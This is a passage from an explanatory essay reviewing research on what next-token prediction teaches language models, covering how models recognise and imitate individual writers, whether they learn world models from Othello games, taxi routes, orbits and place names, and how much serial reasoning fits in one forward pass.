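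Piper found many of the models' stated reasons absurd. Claude associated her with effective altruism, and it justified its answer on the film review by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film. She doubted that they do. She concluded that the models pick up on small habits of prose and then invent a chain of deductions to explain the answer.

Desai and colleagues took a different approach and fact-checked the explanations. Of 5,414 factual claims taken from four models' explanations of ICML reviews, Gemini 4 Argon with a search engine found support for 96%, so the newer models' explanations are mostly accurate about the world. But fact-checking can't show whether a true statement about a researcher's interests played any part in producing the name.

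### Who gets recognised?

In the study by Desai and colleagues, accuracy rose steeply with how much a person had written in public. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 69% of Reddit comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, 13% by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% by people with none. It named the writer of every story by authors whose books had over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by authors with no profile there. Accuracy also differed between forums, at 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Desai's team suggests this may be because AI companies include more programming discussions in their training data.

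AI companies don't disclose their training data, so the team could not count how often each person appeared in it. Instead, they gave the model only a name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than the person's recent activity did. When an account it identified was paired with one it did not, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and had been more active recently about 78% of the time.

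Longer reasoning helped mainly with writers the model knew slightly. At the lowest reasoning effort, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 8% of comments from accounts it rated a little familiar, compared with 38% at the highest. The rate stayed close to 90% for very familiar accounts and rose from zero to about 8% for unfamiliar ones. Similar gains appear when models try to recall obscure facts. Judging a model by a single answer at low effort can therefore underestimate what it has learned about a person.

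These models do not identify people who have little public writing under a stable name, which is most people. They did not recognise Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, Claude guessed Piper and another member of the group, both close friends of the person who wrote them. A predictor would behave this way if the true writer were missing from its mixture and it fell back on the nearest match.

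Models' recognition of AI-written text follows a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but only 20% of texts from eight other developers. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Text from recent models has had little time to appear on the web. Some smaller developers' models may also be hard to identify because they were trained on the larger companies' output.

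An author's name helps a model attribute a text only if the model has associated something with that name. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on matching blog posts to authors listed only by anonymous identifiers. With 15 candidates, the best model was right 8% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. The identifiers carried no information about the bloggers' styles, so the models had nothing to match the posts to.

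Every model in Desai's study had been through post-training, so the results cannot show how much of the ability comes from next-token prediction. The ability depends on a writer's public exposure, which suggests that pretraining supplies the knowledge of each writer, and the trials with GPT-4-base suggest that a base model can already use that knowledge. Post-training may have made the models better at answering the question. The pretraining objective rewards accurate prediction of the next words, but the team did not measure whether a model predicts a writer's words more accurately when it recognises the writer.

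### Where authorship signals arise in a network

Researchers know much less about how a network identifies who wrote a text. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues studied networks that detect whether two academic passages have the same authors (*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, 2026). All the networks started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. Some averaged their activity over all the tokens in a passage before comparing it with another, while others compared passages token by token. Token-by-token comparison found about four times as many of the correct matches.

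Kulumba and colleagues found no sign that these networks had learned more about style, which would be the obvious explanation. They used regression to estimate features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words from each layer. The estimates were equally accurate for every network, including one that had never trained on authorship.

The networks used the information at different layers. The researchers ran each network on a passage by the wrong authors, but replaced the activity at one layer with activity from a passage by the right ones. If the network then classified the passage as a match, that layer already contained the information the later layers needed. The swap worked reliably from layer 10 of 23 in networks that averaged, but only from layer 15 or 16 in networks that compared token by token, which therefore had more layers in which to refine the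 evidence from each token. Finding style features in a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses them to recognise anyone. These networks were encoders, which read a whole passage at once, and they had further training on attribution, so the layer numbers are a poor guide to where a next-token predictor would use such information.

Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, studied style in two small chat models, from the Llama and Qwen families. They had a model produce versions of an author's writing sample, each with one aspect of the style reversed, such as figurative language made literal. For each aspect, they computed a direction from the difference between the network's activity on text in the author's style and on the altered version. Adding a combination of these directions to the network's activity while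 it wrote moved its output towards the author's style.

The directions for different aspects, such as tone, perspective and structure, had a large part in common. Once the researchers removed it, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. The aspect-specific parts that remained also affected style. In one test with Llama, the common part alone gave a style score of 0.27. Adding the aspect-specific parts raised it to 0.34, and adding them in reverse lowered it to 0.15. Tran and colleagues warn that the common part may partly reflect the model that produced the altered versions, so it isn't necessarily a representation of the author. Their work shows that the networks contain usable information about style, but it doesn't explain how a model such as Fable 5.2 comes to name a particular writer.

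### Can models write like a particular person?

The language models that researchers have tested so far mostly do not convincingly imitate the writing of individual ordinary people, although one might expect a network with a good model of a writer to do so.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate the writing of 400 people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. Because imitation is hard to score, the study used four measures. One classifier picked the five most likely authors of each imitation, and another predicted whether the imitation and the original had the same author. A third measure compared features such as vocabulary and punctuation with the person's usual pattern.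 The fourth used a commercial detector to predict whether a human had written the text.

The table shows Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on the first measure. It was one of the better imitators. Each figure is the percentage of texts for which the classifier ranked the true author among its top five.

| Genre | Genuine texts | Imitations with five samples | Imitations with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
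| News | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Email | 80 | 60 | 29 |
| Forum posts | 90 | 36 | 19 |
| Blogs | 96 | 44 | 20 |

The high news score is weak evidence of imitation, as a comparison of the last two columns shows. Even when the model had seen none of the journalist's writing, the classifier traced its articles to the right person 88% of the time, because journalists cover different subjects and the summary revealed the subject. In the other genres, the samples helped a good deal, but the imitations remained far less recognisable than genuine texts.

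The detector accepted over 99% of the genuine texts as human, but at most 54% of any model's imitations in any genre, and usually far fewer. It accepted fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations outside email. Wang and colleagues caution that the detector may be especially sensitive to OpenAI's models.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. They asked the models to imitate each reviewer in a new review, which was of a different kind of product to reduce the influence of topic. They scored the results with a network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same author end up close together. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. An imitation succeeded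 if its distance from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. For every model except Gemini, the average distance between an imitation and its target was greater than that between reviews by two unrelated people.

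Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler of two prompts, 743 sentences in its reviews exactly matched sentences in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 such matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. The other prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini still produced 690 matches. Tran and colleagues found the same problem in their small models, which scored well on style under plain prompting mainly by reusing the sample's wording. Most of the other models in Gupta and Ishihara's study copied too little, repeating fewer phrases than the reviewers themselves did. People have favourite expressions, so an imitation that avoids them all misses part of the style.

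### Why imitation lags behind recognition

Part of the gap may come from comparing different generations of models. Gupta and Ishihara published in November 2026 but tested models available the previous January, and Wang tested even older ones. Desai's recognition results come from much newer models. But the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds, since Opus 4.7 recognised Piper in several genres only a few months after Opus 4.5 failed at nearly every imitation.

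Post-training is a likely cause, because developers train assistants to write in a certain style, which may show in everything they write. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on simple word frequencies to identify whether a human or one of the six models had written a review, and which model it was. It was right 87% of the time, so each model kept its own style even when it was supposed to be writing as 100 different people. Neither imitation study included a base model, though, and we can't tell how much of this style comes from post-training without comparing the same network before and after it.

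Sampling temperature also matters, because low settings remove a writer's less frequent choices even if the network models the writer perfectly. If a writer uses "whilst" 40% of the time and "while" 60%, an imitation at temperature 0, the setting in Wang's study, would never contain "whilst". At 0.7, which Gupta and Ishihara used, "whilst" would still appear about 36% of the time.

Sample size doesn't seem to explain the results. Three reviews come to about 2,100 words, which is very little compared with what a model may have read by a well-known author, but when Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, the results hardly changed. Better instructions made little difference either. Gupta and Ishihara's more detailed prompt raised Gemini's success rate from 29% to 36% and Claude's from 2% to 3%, and lowered Grok's from 3% to zero. Tran and colleagues got better results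 from small models by changing the models' internal activity than by describing the style in a prompt. Their method needed no extra training and only a short sample. This suggests that a network can extract more from a few samples than its output shows when it is only asked to imitate them.

Imitating a writer is also harder in principle than recognising one. A model can recognise a writer from a few telling details, but to imitate one it has to get every habit right at once, including the writer's level of skill, because any consistent error is evidence of imitation. If an imitation differs from the real writer by an average of just 0.02 bits per token, an ideal judge has about 24 bits of evidence after 1,200 tokens, which favours the correct answer by more than ten million to one. Errors may also compound, since the model predicts each new phrase partly from phrases it has already written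 in its own style.

There is some evidence that newer models can imitate writers they already recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit users and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then had it guess who had written the comments. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments. The figure was 4% for the 219 users whom it rated as familiar but had failed to identify, and zero for the 149 who were neither familiar nor identified. Because Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations, it may have responded to associations with the username that a human reader would not notice.

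## Does predicting text teach a model about the world it describes?

A writer's next word depends at least as much on the subject as on the writer's style. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, has made the best-known case that a network can therefore learn about the world from text alone. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. In a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive the day after GPT-4 came out, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network has to learn about the process behind the text to compress it very well.

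### The detective novel

Sutskever's example was a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the task is to predict the name.

Suppose there are ten suspects. A predictor that can't choose between them gives each a probability of 10%, so its loss on the culprit's name is 3.3 bits. A predictor that has worked out the answer and gives the culprit 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits. The example proves that, under this objective, working out what happened lowers the loss on some tokens.

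This doesn't settle what any trained network has learned. A network could do better than 10% without solving the mystery. Culprits in detective novels are rarely the first person the police suspect, and a predictor that used such habits of the genre to give the right name a probability of 30% would make half of the saving. The training data might also have included the novel, or a review that gives away the ending. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, the full saving of 3.2 bits averages only about 0.00003 bits per token, so a network could reach an excellent average loss without solving a single case.

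A world model is an internal representation of the situation that a text describes. The clearest experiments on whether training produces one use artificial worlds so small that researchers know exactly what a correct model would contain.

### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with four discs on the board, so a game can be recorded as a list of up to 60 squares.

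In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues treated these records as a language with 60 tokens. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any sign that a board exists. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (about a quarter of all possible games), and trained a new network on the rest.

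To look for a representation of the board inside the network, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The list of moves doesn't state this directly, because a disc can change colour many times after a player puts it down. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This suggests that most of the information came from what the network had learned rather than from the probe itself.

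A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the network's internal representation of the board would change its predictions. They gave the network part of a game, stopped it at a middle layer, and adjusted its activations until the probe read one chosen disc as the other colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer and let the network finish its prediction. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Measured against the altered board, the network's top predictions now averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors. I would put the most weight on this last result, because memorised games could not supply the legal moves for a position that never occurs.

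Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stores the board in a simpler form than Li's team had thought. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had failed to tell black discs from white, but they could tell with up to 99.6% accuracy whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This encoding is efficient because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. It also made the stored board easy to edit. Adding one fixed direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner in the stored board, and the resulting predictions averaged 0.10 errors.

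The network's internal board doesn't account for everything it does, however. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and many of those are legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also has simpler rules for the endgame. Editing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses both methods at once.

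The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Places and dates

Sutskever used colour as his example of knowledge about the world in a text-only network. Such a network has never processed an image, yet it can output that red is closer to orange than to blue, because information about how things look gradually gets into what people write.

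Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama-2 base models represent where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from them. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 on places left out of the fitting. It was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of which are obscure.

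The regression could get such a score even if the activations only recorded which country a place is in. It could learn where each country is and put every place near the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when fitting the regression. The regression then tended to put a missing country's places in the right direction but at the wrong location, which they considered weak evidence for a real map.

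*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, so no network processes the name. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, calculated from which other words tend to appear nearby. The paper also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. The table compares results on the same held-out items.

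| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error in km | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

Much of the map can therefore be recovered from word associations. For instance, places further east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt". Barenholtz also showed that knowing only each place's country would be enough for an R² of 0.96 or more. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was well above the 0.06 for word vectors.

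*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains where these maps come from. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and the same is true of dates. The paper proves that this pattern produces maps and timelines in word vectors, and finds similar shapes in larger models.

The statistics of text can encode a map only because they reflect where places are in the world, so "statistics or a world model?" is a poor question to ask about geography. It is more useful to ask what a network can do with the information. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track location or date and made some basic interventions on them, but they acknowledge that such a map is one ingredient of a world model and doesn't model how events unfold.

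### A street map that doesn't fit together

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual tests for a world model are too easy. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 will suggest a legal move over 99% of the time. Legal next moves are therefore very weak evidence that a predictor keeps track of the board.

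The compression and distinction tests check a network's predictions further ahead. When two taxi routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the driver has the same options after either one. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both routes. The distinction test uses routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network recognises the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

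The team applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, between the start and end points of real taxi rides. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks. All three gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

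| Training routes | Number of routes | Equivalent routes treated alike | Distinguishing continuations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 31 million | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50% | 100% |

Vafa's team then tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, using the real intersections and adding false streets only when the directions required them. Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers put them into correct directions at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

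The incoherence could make navigation unreliable when a network had to take a detour. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, forcing a detour as a road closure might. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of journeys. It completed 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The same replacements barely reduced the random-walk network's completion rate.

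Large language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the arrangement, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time, and no model did so more than 53% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap is a reason to test both whether a model can solve a task and whether it tracks the task's state.

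### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's explanation. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals so that positions became tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted the orbits very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999.

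Newtonian mechanics describes a solar system by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If a network already represents these quantities, a little further training should be enough to teach it a simple function of them. To test this network, Vafa's team trained copies of it on small datasets of such functions, and the copies' outputs didn't follow the Newtonian quantities. The copies gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly identical states.

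The team then trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems. To find what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

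*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives much of the reason. Part of the problem was the tokens. Each of the 7,000 intervals starts training with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which intervals are close to each other. The network that Vafa's team released had learned this only roughly, and a network without accurate positions can't calculate accurate distances.

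Better positions alone didn't produce Newton's law, though. Liu's team trained transformers on raw coordinates to minimise the squared error of the next position, adding some noise to the inputs so that small mistakes would not build up. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. A network given only the last two represented the force better, at 0.999, and the ellipse worse, at about 0.9. The 100-position network also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise.

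So the network with more data in view had learned Kepler's account of the orbits, which is true, and switching to Newton's would not have lowered its loss. The simulation by Vafa's team left out the planets' pull on one another, so the simulated orbits were exact ellipses. Newton's law is the better theory because it also applies to tides and cannonballs, but the training data included neither.

### When does a shortcut survive?

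A network keeps a shortcut as long as it doesn't increase the loss on its training text. This explains Vafa's street-map results as well as the orbit results. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the loss doesn't measure how well a network predicts what follows one. Random walks include wrong turns of every kind, and rules that work only on direct routes do badly on them.

The random-walk network was also larger than the shortest-route network and had more data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But the network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk network, at 1.5 billion weights, and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network. It did hardly any better than the shortest-route network, which suggests that variety was the main cause. The Othello results fit the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests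 to the two networks from Li's study, the one trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did poorly. Variety and quantity are harder to separate here, because there were only about 140,000 championship games.

Even in random games, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board, and the networks often produced a wrong board that still gave the correct set of legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why networks represent such squares at all. As in the three-bit task that Shai's team used, a network can keep information for later tokens. Later positions can use this information through attention, so training to reduce their losses favors keeping it. The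 network also applies the same weights at every position, so it repeats a calculation that is useful at one point in the game at other points too. Training also directly favors representing the squares that matter for the next move, and linear probes read those squares more accurately than the rest, as this explanation predicts.

The training signal from later tokens also matters for ordinary language. When Rofin's team blocked it while training small models on children's stories, the average loss was about 30% higher, although the models still learned simple syntax. So when a model trains on a detective story, predicting the culprit's name at the end can influence what it learns to record about the clues, provided the clues are still within the text it can read.

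Model size helps with some of this. In Gurnee and Tegmark's study, the R² for locations in New York City rose from 0.22 in the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.36 in the largest, and the R² for the dates of news headlines rose from 0.56 to 0.75. A larger network has room for facts that rarely affect a prediction. But size doesn't remove a shortcut that works. In Liu's experiments on simple waves, which were easier to vary than orbits, more data gave the network a better map of positions, but using more numbers to represent each token soon stopped helping.

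Human writing is much more varied than taxi routes. The location of Lyon affects train timetables, wine reviews and wartime memoirs, and learning a separate rule for each would take more capacity than learning one map. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently diverse data may teach a network about actions and their consequences in this way, and that training on records of actions and their results can improve this knowledge further. But people leave a lot out of what they write, including much that everyone knows and most of what went wrong. On those subjects, a language model is like the network trained only on the shortest route. Predicting the results of unpublished research is a stricter test, because no text contains the answer.

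### Facts and writers' beliefs

Text describes the world as its writers understand it, and they are sometimes wrong. Suppose that 30% of the people on a travel forum think Sydney is the capital of Australia. After "the capital of Australia is", the best prediction for a post on that forum gives Sydney a probability of 30%, and the best prediction for an atlas gives it almost none. The true answer affects these predictions only through what the writers have learned from maps, teachers and corrections.

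A language model could learn that Australia's capital is Canberra and separately estimate how well informed the writer is, or it could learn one set of associations for forums and another for atlases. Both approaches would predict text from forums and atlases equally well, but only the first would help much in predicting text from a new kind of writer.

In detective novels, what characters believe often differs from what happened. Suppose a sergeant who hasn't seen a hidden letter accuses the gardener in chapter ten, and the detective names the doctor as the culprit on the last page. To predict both accusations, a network needs to keep track of both what happened and what the sergeant has found out.

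The experiments that Andreas described offer some evidence that models distinguish what is true from what a writer believes. Models answered questions about common misconceptions far more truthfully in the role of a careful professor than after a prompt full of conspiracy theories, although neither prompt supplied the answers. They must therefore have learned many of the true answers along with the popular false ones, and the supposed writer affected which answers they gave. This is one reason a base model may repeat a common falsehood even when it has also learned the correction. Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia is weaker evidence, because its writers disagreed about propositions that were neither true nor false. A network could represent what each writer believed without representing any facts.

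Evidence from inside networks is weaker. Researchers have trained probes to identify true statements, but Barenholtz cites two studies in which the probes failed to generalise in basic ways. Zhu and colleagues (2024), whom Barenholtz also cites, used probes to read what a character in a story believes. Barenholtz's own results on emotion are a reason for caution about such findings. Static word vectors identified which of twelve emotions a character felt in 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for guessing, even though the stories never named the emotion. Words about funerals are enough to suggest grief, and a character's mistaken belief might also show in the vocabulary.

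Stories that use the same words in a different order would avoid this problem. The sergeant knows where the letter is if he leaves the room after the doctor hides it, but not if he leaves before. The two versions have the same average word vector, so a probe that told them apart would have to use information the network had computed from the order of events. Changing the network's representation of the sergeant's belief, as Li's team changed its representation of a disc, would then show whether the network uses it to predict what he says.

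## How much reasoning can a model do when it predicts one token at a time?

To predict what the sergeant says, a network has to use the order of events to infer what he knows. The novelist may have spent an afternoon on the line, but the network makes one forward pass per token, which is a single run from the input text through a fixed number of layers to a set of probabilities. It uses the same layers whether the next token is "the" or the name of the murderer.

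Each layer does an enormous amount of arithmetic, but mostly in parallel. A thousand people could split up the job of counting the red cars in a thousand photographs, but they couldn't split up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. A model's reasoning in a forward pass therefore depends on how many successive steps fit into it, where each step needs the result of the one before.

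### Serial steps in a forward pass

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on this number for Google's open Gemma 3 models. They broke each network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counted the operations along the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For the largest model, which has 27 billion weights, the limit is

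11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens in the text)

This comes to 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a limit of 21,235 for a newer Gemma 4 model. These numbers look large because each operation is small. A single layer needs many operations to compute its sums, so a network could follow far fewer clues in a treasure hunt than these limits suggest.

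According to the formula, doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Attention does give the network access to results from earlier tokens. For example, it can work out at the end of chapter three who was in the house and keep the answer where later positions can read it. But inside the network, information moves only onwards through the text and upwards through the layers, so a calculation completed in the last layer at one token can't feed into the first layer at the next. A longer text therefore makes room for more parallel work but hardly any more steps in a row.

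Sampling lets results from the model's last layer return to its first. Once the program has added a token to the text, the next forward pass can use whatever result that token expresses, starting from the first layer. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer can start each step from the result of the last one.

### What a fixed depth rules out

A text might say which of five cups a ball is under, then list a long series of swaps between cups. To say where the ball ends up, a reader needs to remember only its current position and update it after each swap. Computer scientists call such a procedure a finite-state machine.

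*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) studied how intermediate tokens change the problems a transformer can solve. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of reasonable size can solve these problems without getting deeper as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out some finite-state machines, including the one for the cups, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared. If they are right, no single transformer can immediately give the right answer for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

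A network can partly get around this limit by working on many swaps at once. It could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs. 64 swaps would then take 6 rounds instead of 64. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely held conjectures are correct, low-depth circuits can't do this in general.

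Writing out intermediate steps changes which problems a model can solve, and the effect depends on the number of steps. The table gives Merrill and Sabharwal's results for an input of n tokens.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and no known example of a problem where it helps |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the one for the cups |
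| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the cups example, the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, so each forward pass needs only the last position and the next swap. The general proof works similarly, with one token for each step of a simple computer. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues, in which written steps let a network of fixed depth solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

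These theorems concern what a slightly idealised transformer could do with some set of weights. They don't show that training on text would produce those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the last row of the table would often require too many forward passes to run in practice.

### Looking past the next token

A good prediction of the next word often depends on the word after it, even though the name "next-token prediction" suggests a network that considers only one word at a time. For example, after "The animal with the trunk is", the correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with "an", and most of that total comes from "an elephant". A network that didn't consider the noun until after the article would have to guess between "a" and "an".

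Researchers have found this kind of anticipation inside trained models. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025), some models had internal features that represented an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and caused the model to output "an" instead of "a". Removing the features changed the output. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar behaviour across 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

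In these cases, anticipating the noun lowers the loss on the next token. A network can also do work at one position that helps only at later ones, as experiments by Shai's and Rofin's teams showed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Their alternative explanation is "breadcrumbs", in which the network computes only what it needs for the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. To tell the two apart, they trained some networks "myopically", meaning they stopped the losses at later tokens from shaping the calculations at earlier positions.

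They first built an artificial task that required preparation. The network received a stream of random numbers and usually had to output the current one. Occasionally it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum, which a two-layer network can't do well all at once. The normally trained network calculated each sine as soon as the number arrived, even when sums came up only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never used. In that 1% version, its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answered zero.

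On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 network reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, an increase of less than 4%. Rofin's team found a much larger effect on children's stories. One reason for the difference may be that Wu and colleagues trained on passages of at most 64 tokens, so early preparation had few later tokens to help predict. A network that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of context. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family, where the largest model tested had 2.8 billion weights.

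The best-known example of looking ahead comes from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the second line began. They had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

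The team changed those features to test whether they influenced the line. When they subtracted the "rabbit" concept from the model's internal state at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model had adjusted the words leading up to the new ending to fit it, so the earlier state influenced the whole line.

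*What's the plan?* tests many more models than Anthropic did, using simpler methods, and also finds that altering a model's internal activity can change its rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, under which a model's representation of a later word must cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead by this standard. Pushing models towards a chosen rhyme brought out some planning, and more of it in larger models.

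How far ahead a network looks also depends on what its training data require. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that networks trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths through graphs also held information about much later tokens.

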